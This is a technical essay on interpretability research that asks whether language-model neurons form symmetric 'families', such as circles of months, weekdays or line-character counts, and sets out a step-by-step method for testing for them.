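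Five of the seven models that Storan and colleagues examined had these patterns in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the positions matched the real sky with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. The symmetry was only approximate, as grouping pairs of objects by the angle between them explained 49% of the variance in the model's similarities.

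Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in astronomy books. Four of 24 books passed a test of whether co-occurrence tracks real positions, and embeddings from those four matched positions in the sky with a score of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Selecting books this way favours a positive result. The 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, 130 times as long, showed almost no relation between co-occurrence and position, so the symmetry seems to be limited to a particular kind of writing. They acknowledge that many sets of words will have no such symmetry.

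### A circle of months is not a set of month neurons

The theory predicts only how similar the words' vectors are, as measured by their dot products, so a circle of months doesn't imply a family of twelve month neurons. Rotating the whole activation space leaves every dot product the same but can completely change what each neuron responds to. Karkada and colleagues state that the embeddings are determined only up to such transformations.

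The four seasons again make this concrete. Each row below lists the activations of four neurons under two different codes.

| Season | Wave neurons | Season neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.69, 0.67, 0, 0.27 | 0.96, 0.21, 0.01, 0.21 |
| Summer | 0.69, 0, 0.67, −0.27 | 0.21, 0.96, 0.21, 0.01 |
| Autumn | 0.69, −0.67, 0, 0.27 | 0.01, 0.21, 0.96, 0.21 |
| Winter | 0.69, 0, −0.67, −0.27 | 0.21, 0.01, 0.21, 0.96 |

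Apart from rounding, both codes give dot products of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, so they fit the co-occurrence matrix equally well. The season neurons are a family because moving to the next season shifts their activations by one place. Of the wave neurons, one never changes, one alternates, and the other two follow a cosine and a sine. They aren't a family, because moving to the next season changes signs as well as positions. Since one code is a rotation of the other, evidence about the circle alone can't distinguish them.

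Something else would have to align the circle with the neurons, and the activation function is an obvious candidate. A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, which rules out the wave code. This constraint also leaves the season code almost no freedom to rotate, because rotating the activations of the first and third season neurons together by half a degree would make one of them negative.

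*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) proves that if the responses of a set of non-negative neurons are different enough from one another, any rotation that keeps them all non-negative only reorders the neurons. In its example, neurons respond to different places along a line. When the responses overlap little, the neurons are uniquely determined, but when they overlap a lot, a rotation can produce a different pair of neurons with the same dot products. Month neurons that also fire for several neighbouring months may therefore not be the only way to represent the circle of months.

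Research on networks that preserve similarity goes further and suggests that non-negative neurons will divide the circle among themselves. The intuition, from *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019), is that two lists of non-negative activations have a dot product of zero only if no neuron is active in both, so very different inputs have to activate different neurons. According to *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), the best solution for a circle is a set of neurons with overlapping responses, each responding to one stretch of it. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) reports simulations in which a network with 100 output neurons learned such local responses from inputs that varied in only two dimensions.

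Those networks are trained to preserve similarities, while a language model is trained to predict the next token. Their results show that a circle can become a neuron family, but they don't establish that this happens in a transformer. The theorem also takes the similarities as given, and the wider theory behind it assumes more neurons than inputs and a penalty on activity. A language model has many more inputs than neurons, and superposition may spread the representation of a month across neurons that also respond to unrelated things.

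Sparsity could help align the circle in a similar way. Rotation preserves the sum of squared activations, which is 1 in both codes, so a penalty on squares would be the same for both. But the absolute values add up to 1.63 for the wave code and 1.38 for the season code, so a penalty on absolute values would favour the season neurons. SAEs use penalties of this kind, so an SAE might produce season features even if the network had no season neurons. Ordinary language-model training usually has no such penalty on activations.

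For two-element changes, the question is whether an axis becomes one neuron or two. Swapping masculine and feminine reverses the sign of b in the word example, and a pair of ReLU neurons could represent the two signs separately. Dorrell and colleagues study a related choice in the retina, where some cells respond to high values of a quantity and others to low values. In their model, a quantity I that is never negative needs only one kind of cell if

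probability that I = 0 > (average of I)² ÷ average of I²

If I is otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 43%. If something similar holds for language, an attribute that is absent from most text might have one neuron with no partner. Nobody has shown that the formula applies to transformers.

Karkada and colleagues measured the circle in the transformer's residual stream, which has no activation function of its own. If an MLP neuron's input vector lies in the plane of the circle, the neuron's weighted sum follows a cosine over the year, and the ReLU sets the negative half to zero.

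Suppose the cosine peaks at 1. It falls to 0.87 for the months on either side, so a bias of −0.9 would leave the neuron active for just one month. Twelve neurons with this bias and evenly spaced input vectors would form an exact month family. But the same circle could feed two neurons, or none, because the geometry doesn't determine the input vectors. Gated neurons are even less constrained, since their activations can be negative.

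The task may determine the input vectors instead. In the modular-addition networks, the neurons had phases spread around the circle. Similar neurons might help a language model work out which month comes five months after November. Karkada and colleagues mention research suggesting that language models use circular features for such calculations.

Even then, the number of neurons need not match the number of months. Eight evenly spaced neurons are 45 degrees apart, so a shift of three months, or 90 degrees, would move activity exactly two neurons along, while a shift of one month would move it only part of the way to the next neuron. With seven neurons, no shift of whole months shorter than a full year would reorder the activations exactly, even though the neurons would also be evenly spaced.

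## Which families have been reported inside language models?

Researchers don't yet know whether language models contain neuron families. The natural candidates are sets of neurons for analogous things, such as one word in different contexts, different human or programming languages, past, present and future tense, or the members of a category such as months, weekdays or hexadecimal digits. Researchers have reported several such sets and often call them families, but under the stricter definition used here, most are neuron types or can't be classified yet.

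| Reported set | Units | Change that might relate the members | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans | Neurons | Exchange the surrounding language | Undecided |
| Human and programming languages | Neurons | Exchange the language | Undecided |
| Sports, world regions, kinds of document | Neurons | None that covers the whole set | Type |
| Letters of the alphabet | Neurons | Exchange the letters | Undecided |
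| Position in the text | Neurons | Shift the text | Type |
| Last digit of a number | Features | Add one | Undecided |
| Days and months | Directions in a plane | Move forward by one | Family, in the prompts tested |
| Characters so far in a line | Features | Add characters | Family, but inexact |
| Countries, words and verbs | Groups of features | Exchange one for another | Undecided |
| Grammatical concepts in many languages | Features | Exchange the language | Often invariant |

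None of the studies behind this table directly measured how closely f(gx) = P_g f(x) holds. The evidence is good enough to call two sets of features families, with some qualifications, but it isn't that strong for any set of neurons.

### One word in three languages

The most suggestive examples are three neurons that respond to the word "die". Researchers found them in the early layers of transformers with an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. One fires on "die" in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none fires on the English verb. Many other early neurons in these models detect a particular token in a particular language. Together, these neurons could form a family that varies by token and language, much as colour contrast detectors vary by hue and orientation.

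The transformation that relates these three neurons is hard to name. It is better to keep "die" and replace the text around it with text in another language than to use translation, which doesn't preserve the word. "Die" means "the" in German and Afrikaans but usually means "that" or "who" in Dutch, so translating "die Frau" into Dutch gives "de vrouw", which should activate none of the three neurons.

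Even then, the three languages may not be interchangeable. Afrikaans developed from Dutch, so the Dutch and Afrikaans neurons might each respond weakly to the other's language. Suppose the German, Dutch and Afrikaans neurons respond as follows.

| Surrounding text | German neuron | Dutch neuron | Afrikaans neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Afrikaans | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

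Exchanging Dutch and Afrikaans reorders the activations exactly. Exchanging German and Dutch doesn't, because it predicts (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) for Dutch text, while the table has (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The three neurons would then contain a family of two, with the German neuron outside it. Nobody has published the measurements needed to fill in this table for the real neurons. The evidence for them comes mainly from the texts that activate them most strongly, which show little about their weaker responses.

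### Neurons for a language or a kind of text

Other neurons stay active throughout one kind of text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a limited number of neurons. When the limit is one, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the property.

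Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find neurons for French text, code in the programming language Go, and documents from the US Patent Office. One neuron fires on the word "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use that word. They call such context neurons a "monosemantic neuron family", where "monosemantic" means that each neuron responds to exactly one feature.

Setting a context neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text of the matching kind and hardly affected its predictions on other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the average loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

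That supports the claims about individual neurons, but the French and patent neurons are still only of the same type. A French neuron and a German neuron could belong to a family, but finding one neuron for each language is weak evidence that they do, because a probe always returns the best neuron for its label, even if the neurons for different labels have little in common.

The exceptions would be more informative. The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, so if the language neurons form a family, the German neuron should fire on German names in non-German text. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments, so if the code neurons are related by exchanging programming languages, the rest shouldn't fire there either.

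Another set in the same paper shows how this can go wrong. The probes found neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's response to every token, most detected their sport in general. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to detect Canada. If it does, replacing another sport with hockey in a text would still move activity from that sport's neuron to the hockey neuron. But a text about Canadian politics would also activate the hockey neuron, and there is no corresponding text for the other sports.

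Looking at single neurons may also miss word-level families in ordinary models. Gurnee and colleagues found that the early layers detect phrases such as "social security" with several neurons at once. Three such neurons each also respond to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" from nearly everything else. A set of phrase features could therefore form a family even if no set of neurons does.

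More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the directions that SAEs find. If so, researchers may be able to describe some computations with a manageable number of neurons without first training an SAE, which gives some reason to keep searching among neurons. But sparsity doesn't imply that any of those neurons are transformed copies of each other.

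*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) makes context neurons easier to find in the first layer of GPT2-Small. Attention heads in this layer collect information from earlier tokens by weighting each token's contribution and dividing by a total. For some heads, this total stays nearly constant across texts of the same general kind, so measuring it on one sample text is enough to approximate the heads' combined output as a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens.

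Using that formula and the model's weights, the researchers found hundreds of neurons that respond to broad properties of the context, including some that hadn't fired at all on the sample text. The method could help compare candidate family members because it shows which surrounding words activate each neuron. However, the paper's stated aim is to find context neurons, not to relate them by a transformation.

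### Letters and positions

The largest catalogue of supposed families is in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024). They looked for neurons that recur in separately trained networks because they expected such neurons to be easier to interpret. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT2 models that differed only in their random seeds, and calculated how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other models.

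With so many neurons to choose from, the best match will have some correlation by chance. To correct for this, they also compared each neuron with random combinations of the other model's neurons. The neuron's score is

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among random combinations

where both averages run over the other four models. They call a neuron universal if its score exceeds 0.5, and acknowledge that no principle determines this threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The figure was similar for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and about 4.2% for GPT2-small, so the paper summarises the result as 1–5%.

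A universal neuron may have no related neurons in its own network. To sort the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test took a yes-or-no property of the token, such as whether it contains a digit, and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation that property explained. They therefore classified each neuron by the property that best explained its activation, not by a transformation from one neuron to another.

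The alphabet neurons are the best candidates for a family. Each fires most strongly on the token for a single letter and less strongly on other tokens that begin with that letter. Universal neurons of this kind exist for 18 of the 26 letters. The same specific two-level response recurs from letter to letter, which is more convincing evidence of a family than a label alone.

Some of the eight missing letters may still have neurons in GPT2-medium that fall below the threshold because their matches in another model are weaker. A clearer problem is that some letters have several nearly identical neurons. If "a" has two neurons and "b" has one, the token "a" might produce activations of (1, 0.8, 0) and "b" might produce (0, 0, 1), and no reordering turns the first list into the second.

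Replacing every letter with the next one also works poorly in running text. It turns "cat" into "dbu", which hardly occurs in English and which the tokenizer would split differently. It works better in lists labelled (a), (b), (c), where the letters are separate tokens and moving the labels forward leaves ordinary text. Alphabet neurons might form a family on such lists but not in running text.

Position neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of the token. Inserting words at the beginning shifts every later position, so if these neurons were copies of one template, activity would move from one neuron to the next. But Gurnee and colleagues found a variety of response patterns, so the neurons are better described as a type than as a family. Some might still belong to smaller families with matching patterns.

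The catalogue also includes neurons that respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma. If the model also has a neuron that responds to a comma as the current token, the two would form part of a translation family. The previous-token neuron would be active at the position just after a comma, and moving the text one place to the right would put the comma at that position and activate the current-token neuron there instead. The two neurons would probably be in different layers, since GPT2-medium's current-token neurons are mostly in the first two layers and its previous-token neurons are most common a few layers later.

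The remaining categories are looser still. One contains neurons for grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Another contains neurons for topics, including three that respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Japanese place names could replace Canadian ones, but Latin America is a group of countries, so it has no equally direct replacement.

Gurnee and colleagues also group neurons by their effects. Some raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, while others lower it. In some pairs, the two neurons have opposite output vectors, much like the pairs of Gabor filters with opposite weights in InceptionV1. These opposite outputs aren't evidence of a family, because they don't determine when the neurons fire.

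### Days and months that the model computes with

The best evidence for a family in a language model concerns directions, not neurons. Text statistics could cause months to form a circle in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use the circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found circles automatically and then tested whether models use such circles to calculate dates.

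They started with SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE directions that point in similar ways, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the results. In GPT-2, the shapes included circles with the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order. In Mistral, they found circles for days and months.

Next, they asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right even though it has both circles, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

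Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circles by changing the activations. For each layer, they found a plane in which the starting days lay around a circle. They replaced the point for the actual starting day with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. If the model uses the circle, changing the starting day from Monday to Tuesday should change the answer to "two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Thursday.

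In early layers, moving the point to another day's position had almost the same effect on the scores of the old and new answers as replacing the layer's whole activation. The researchers also moved the point to places no real day occupies, at different angles and distances from the centre. Mistral's answers depended on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

We can use the circle to construct a family. Choose seven directions in the plane, one pointing to each day, and measure how far the activation extends along each. For an ideal circle of radius 1, Monday gives

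(1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62)

and Tuesday gives the same numbers shifted by one place. These directions satisfy the definition of a family to the extent that the days are evenly spaced. The qualification is that the evidence for their use comes from one form of question about days and one about months. In other text, a mention of Monday might not lie in the same place on the circle.

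The experiments intervene on hidden states, so they don't identify which MLP neurons, if any, use the circle. The seven days also seem to be points on a continuous loop, because Mistral's activation moves towards the previous day when the text mentions something "very early" on a day, and towards the next day when it mentions something "very late".

The search would probably have missed some other kinds of family. It gives higher scores to groups of directions that can't be divided into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Seven separate features with only one active at a time would score badly, although they would be an unusually clean family. Grouping directions by similarity would also miss families whose features are at right angles to each other. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes, and these limitations may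 be part of the reason.

Language models may also have a cyclic family for ordinary numbers. Engels and colleagues mention earlier work by Gould and colleagues on how language models increment numbers, which found features that each respond to all numbers with the same last digit. Adding one to a number should move activity from the feature for 3 to the feature for 4, and from the feature for 9 back to the feature for 0. The ten features would then form a cyclic family, even though the numbers themselves extend along a line. Deciding whether they do would require comparing how the ten features respond to the same numbers before and after adding one.

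### Counting characters in a line

The features most like curve detectors count the characters in a line of text. When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although its input is tokens, not characters.

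Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They analysed a language model's activations with a crosscoder that had ten million features, and averaged each feature's activation at each character count along the line. The activations of ten features rose and fell smoothly as the line grew longer. One feature was active at about 35 to 55 characters and the next at about 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors.

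Averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of the variation. Usually two of the ten features are active at once, and combining them gives a point on the curve between their directions. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

Experiments confirmed that the model uses this information. Removing the six-dimensional part of the activation mainly hurt predictions of line breaks. In another test, on a line with 42 characters so far, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they replaced only the six-dimensional part.

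These results justify calling the features a family, but not an exact one. As with nesting depths, the features at the two ends have a neighbour on only one side. The features for higher counts also respond to wider ranges, so adding 10 characters has different effects at different counts. Suppose four features peak at 10, 20, 40 and 80 characters. Adding 10 moves a count of 10 to the next peak, but moves a count of 40 only a quarter of the way. Doubling the count moves activity exactly one feature along, except from the last feature. If the widths of the real features grow in proportion to the count, multiplication would describe the family better than addition.

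The weights that use the count also repeat in a regular way. One attention head compares the current character count with the line width, which the model stores at the previous line break. Its weights align each count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends most strongly to that line break when the line is almost full. A line with 42 of 50 characters and one with 92 of 100 both have eight left. To the extent that the head responds the same way to both, it follows the rule W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), where T adds 50 characters to both the count and the width. Other heads respond to different amounts of remaining space, and the heads together estimate that space more precisely.

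Gurnee and colleagues found that crosscoders of different sizes divided this curve in much the same way, whereas the earlier concern was that a larger SAE might simply divide a curve into more pieces. They suggest that the start of the line fixes the features in place, which couldn't happen on a closed circle because it has no starting point.

Larger crosscoders did split some features for another reason. Three features covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fired for every line width, one fired more on wide lines, and one fired more near the end of a line. They would look like duplicates in a test that only averages over line widths.

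Gurnee and colleagues explain how attention heads build the count, and their ten features are crosscoder directions, so their results don't establish that any MLP neurons form a family. They argue that the geometric description is simpler than the list of features in this case. The geometric description was practical because they already knew how to measure the quantity that varies along the curve.

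### Exchanging countries, words and verbs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for larger units that they could swap. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with combinations of a concept and a relation, such as the capital city of China. They linked SAE features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together across the prompt, and left out features that are active in too much other text. The linked features formed modules, some for concepts and others for relations.

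To replace a concept, the researchers turned off the module for the concept in the prompt and turned up the module for another. Turning off the China module and turning up the Nigeria module changed the model's answer from Beijing to Abuja. Replacing the relation "capital city" with "language" changed the answer to Chinese, and replacing both the country and the relation changed it to English, an official language of Nigeria. The average success rates varied widely.

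| What they replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The country modules are the most plausible family. Countries have no natural order, so exchanging any two should exchange their modules and leave the others unchanged. The strongest China module was the same for questions about China's capital and currency, so it doesn't seem to depend on the relation. The relations form a type, because no general transformation turns a capital city into a currency.

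The experiment tests whether exchanging modules changes the answer, not whether exchanging the names in the text exchanges the activations. The researchers also tuned how strongly to turn up a module, so the modules' normal strengths could be quite different. In a strict family, each feature in one country's module would match a feature in another's, with similar activations when the names are exchanged.

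The results indicate that some verbs are far from interchangeable. Replacements involving "possess" succeeded only 6% of the time, and those involving "sink" 20%, whether the researchers were switching from the verb or to it. Deng and colleagues suggest that their method didn't find stable modules for these verbs. The poor results could therefore come from the method, but we still can't treat the verb modules as copies of one template.

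### Grammar that languages share

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found that models often use the same feature for plural nouns in French and in German, rather than a family with one member per language. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, whose training data are mostly English, and of Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

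For each grammatical concept and language, they trained a classifier on the model's activations and identified the 32 SAE features that most affected its answer. They then measured the overlap between two languages as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. The overlap reached about 50%, which means that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

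The classifiers also depended on the shared features. Removing every feature listed for at least two languages reduced their average accuracy to 61% for Llama, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. Two languages is a low threshold for calling a feature shared, but the second result indicates that the classifiers depended mostly on the most widely shared features.

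These grammatical features are invariant to a change of language, so each is a family with one member. This is evidence that the model doesn't keep a separate copy of each one for every language, at least in the middle layer. Sharing also makes sense if the model has limited capacity, since representing plurals separately in 23 languages would take 23 features instead of one.

This result doesn't rule out the families suggested by the "die" neurons, which are in early layers. A model could detect words in a language-specific way at first and combine them into shared grammatical features later, just as InceptionV1 combines oriented neurons into invariant ones. The method may also undercount language-specific features. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text, where a feature for Turkish plurals would rarely be active, so an SAE might not learn it. They checked that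 the SAEs reconstructed activations for other languages well, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The shared features could also form families under other changes. Replacing singular nouns with plural ones might move activity from a singular feature to a plural feature in every language. Those two features would be invariant to language but equivariant to number, much as the line-detector circuit in InceptionV1 is invariant to hue but equivariant to rotation. Brinkmann and colleagues used their features to change grammatical number, gender and tense in translations. This suggests that the features affect what the model writes, but a two-member family would also require the singular and plural features to exchange activations when the text switches between singular and plural.

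## How would one test for a family among language-model neurons?

The curve-detector experiments are a good guide to testing language-model neurons, but with text the researcher has to decide which substitution counts as the transformation, as rotation does for images. The seven steps below are a proposal, with the days of the week as the example. They combine methods from separate studies, none of which carried out the whole procedure.

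### Step 1: Fix the transformation and the group

The transformation replaces the name of each day in a text with the name of the next day, so the predicted group is a cycle with seven members. Researchers should write down this prediction and the main alternatives before they look at any neurons, because afterwards they could probably find some transformation that fits almost any seven neurons.

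One rival explanation is that the neurons treat days as numbers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, and 15 of them also met the researchers' criterion for weekday questions. The neurons fire periodically as the sum increases, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 but not 7.

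An idealised pair of these neurons shows how a weekday test could go wrong. Suppose one neuron fires for odd numbers and the other for even ones, and the days from Monday to Sunday are numbered consecutively. Moving forward a day swaps the two neurons' activations, except from Sunday to Monday, because those days' numbers are six apart and so are both odd or both even. The pair is therefore a family under adding one, but not under the weekly cycle. A test that tried only a few days could easily miss the difference.

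The researcher must also choose in advance where in the text to record the neurons' activations. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of weekdays at the token that names the day. At the end of the question, where the addition takes place, they found no reliable circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was present by layer 18. A search for day neurons should therefore start at the token that names the day.

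### Step 2: Write prompts that differ only in the day

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each in seven versions, one for each day of the week. All seven day names are single tokens in the three models they studied, so changing the day leaves every other token in place. Months would be harder, because "May" has other meanings.

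Matched prompts are important because the surrounding text strongly affects a weekday's activations. Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. In the plane of the weekday circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. The researchers then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each weekday, and subtracted the average activation of the seven. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius, because the context mostly moved all seven days together.

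Each sentence should also sound about equally natural with every day of the week. "On Sunday, she went to church" is more plausible than the same sentence with "Tuesday", and a neuron might respond to that difference. Some day names are also more common than others, which the choice of sentences can't change. One can partly check for this effect by counting how often each name occurs in ordinary text and seeing whether the strength of the neurons' responses tracks those counts.

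A test that changes anything besides the day needs control phrases. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moves a day's representation towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle is continuous. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states in a circle than like points on a continuous loop. That result concerns the residual stream, but it makes looking for separate day neurons more reasonable.

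### Step 3: Choose neurons on half of the prompts

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Suppose that no neuron in one layer responds to the day of the week, so average activations for each day vary only by chance. A search for the neuron with the most extreme response to Monday would still typically find one about four standard errors above its usual level. Repeating the search for the other six days would produce a convincing but spurious set of seven day neurons.

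As with images, the choice and the measurement must therefore use separate halves of the data. All seven versions of a sentence must stay in the same half. Otherwise, a neuron that responds oddly to one sentence could pass in both halves because of that sentence.

An alternative is to choose neurons by their effects on the answer, which doesn't directly reward the pattern of responses that the test is looking for. Arora and colleagues score each neuron with an attribution method called RelP:

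score = Δv × ∂m/∂v

Here Δv is the difference in the neuron's activation between two matched prompts, and m is the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers. The gradient ∂m/∂v is calculated in a simplified copy of the model that replaces nonlinear operations with linear approximations. For weekdays, one prompt could ask for the day after Monday and the other for the day after Tuesday, with m comparing the scores for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

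Held-out prompts protect against noise, but a search through thousands of neurons may still find seven that really do respond in a regular pattern for reasons unrelated to the week. If the search takes account of responses to neighbouring days, one should repeat it with the days in scrambled orders and compare how well the best seven neurons score each time. It also makes sense to try the whole procedure on seven words with no natural order, such as names of animals, where it should find no cycle, and on a small modular-addition network known to contain a cyclic family, which it should find.

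### Step 4: Fill in the neuron-by-day table

The table has a row for each chosen neuron and a column for each day. Each entry is the neuron's average activation on that day's token across the sentences kept for measurement. In gated networks, activations can be negative, and a neuron may activate positively for some things and negatively for others. Arora and colleagues therefore label their neurons with a plus or minus, and a family test could treat the two signs as separate candidates.

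Averages can hide differences, so one should also check the definition of a family sentence by sentence. Suppose the Monday neuron responds to Monday with 1.0 in one sentence and 0.2 in another, while the Tuesday neuron responds to Tuesday with 0.2 and 1.0 in the same two sentences. Both average 0.6, so the table appears to show a perfect match. But replacing Monday with Tuesday doesn't give the Tuesday neuron the Monday neuron's original activation in either sentence.

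### Step 5: Compare groups against shuffled labels

Suppose each of the seven neurons has an activation of 1 for its own day and 0 for every other day. In calendar order, the table of activations is the identity matrix, which is circulant and so fits the weekly cycle perfectly. But the table is the same for all 5,040 possible orders of the days, as long as the neurons are put in the same order, so it contains no evidence that Tuesday comes after Monday.

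Shuffling the row labels but not the column labels would conceal the problem. That was enough for the four curve detectors because the order of the angles wasn't in doubt. For the days, it would give 720 distinct results, only one of which fits perfectly. The weekly cycle would seem to pass a demanding test, but the shuffle would only confirm that each neuron prefers the day we named it after. Testing the order of the days requires applying the same shuffle to both rows and columns.

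The seven neurons in this example could still be a family, but under every reordering of the days, not specifically the weekly cycle. For the table to support a cycle, the neurons need graded responses to nearby days. Suppose each neuron responds with 1.0 to its own day, 0.4 to the days on either side, 0.1 to days two away and 0 to days three away. The table below compares this case with the identity matrix by giving the share of variance that remains after averaging the entries that each group maps to one another.

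| Changes in the group | Free values | Identity matrix | Graded responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 100% | 100% |
| Move every day forward | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Move forward or reverse the week | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Exchange working days, or Saturday with Sunday | 6 | 100% | 80% |
| Exchange any days | 2 | 100% | 77% |

A circulant table has seven free values, one for each number of days from the neuron's own day to the day in the text. If direction doesn't matter, so that three days forward counts the same as three days back, four values remain. If swapping any two days leaves the table unchanged, two remain, one for the neuron's own day and one for all other days. The gap between 77% and 100% is the evidence for a cycle.

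The group that separates working days from the weekend is a serious alternative to the cyclic group, because people use Saturday and Sunday differently from other days. It has nearly as many free values as the cyclic group, so if the cyclic group fits better, greater flexibility can't be the only reason.

For the graded table, no incorrect order keeps more than 88% of the variance, and the best incorrect orders swap two neighbouring days. But the 5,040 orders produce only 120 different sets of shifts, so the correct set would come first by chance once in 120 times. For example, the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday moves forward two days at each step, and repeating that step produces every shift of the ordinary week. Both orders therefore get the same score. The neurons' responses can still be used to distinguish them, because neurons in a calendar family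 should respond more strongly to the next day than to the day after that.

Real tables are noisy, and a group that allows more free values always keeps at least as much variance. In a table of random numbers, averaging over the seven shifts would keep about 12.5% of the variance, compared with 2% for averaging over all exchanges. It is fairer to calculate the averages on some sentences and use them to predict the table for others. Storan and colleagues did this with Bach's chords. On held-out chorales, the symmetry with 19 free values predicted about as well as each of seven alternatives, including an unrestricted table with 300, and it needed fewer chorales to predict well. A weekday cycle should predict the table for new sentences better than the two-value table and the weekend table do, and about as well as the unrestricted one.

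### Step 6: Check whether the weights repeat

Neurons that fire for only one day may still have graded inputs. Suppose the days lie on an ideal circle of radius 1, and a neuron's input vector points towards Monday. With a bias of −0.9, its sums before the activation function are:

| Day | Sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | −0.28 | 0 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −1.12 | 0 |
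| Thursday, Friday | −1.80 | 0 |

Seven neurons like this would have a table of activations proportional to the identity matrix, but their table of sums would be clearly graded, so the sums are worth recording too. One can also take the dot product of each neuron's input vector with the average residual-stream vector for each day.

These dot products need careful interpretation because language models already represent the days in a circle. Any neurons whose input vectors point towards the seven days will therefore have graded dot products, whether or not the model uses the order of the days.

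The output vectors could provide stronger evidence. To see which days a neuron promotes directly, we take the dot product of its output vector with the vector the model uses to score each day as the next token. Suppose the Monday neuron promotes "Tuesday", the Tuesday neuron promotes "Wednesday", and so on around the week. Of the 5,040 ways to reorder the days and their neurons together, only the seven shifts around the week leave this pattern unchanged, so it would support a cycle even if every neuron fired for just one day.

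If an earlier and a later layer both contain seven day neurons, one can also test the connections between them. The direct connection between two neurons is roughly the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector with the later neuron's input vector. Under the rule W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), seven values should determine all 49 connections. As with the activations, the connections count as evidence for a cycle only if they also differ from the two-value pattern.

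Gated models such as Llama-3.1-8B have two input vectors for each neuron, a gate vector g and an up vector u. For a residual-stream vector h, the activation is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Each input vector needs its own table. Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of their 28 neurons used one vector to read the starting day, month or hour and the other to read how far to count. In questions of that kind, a neuron's response to Monday depends on the number of days to add, so a single table of responses to days would mix several patterns together.

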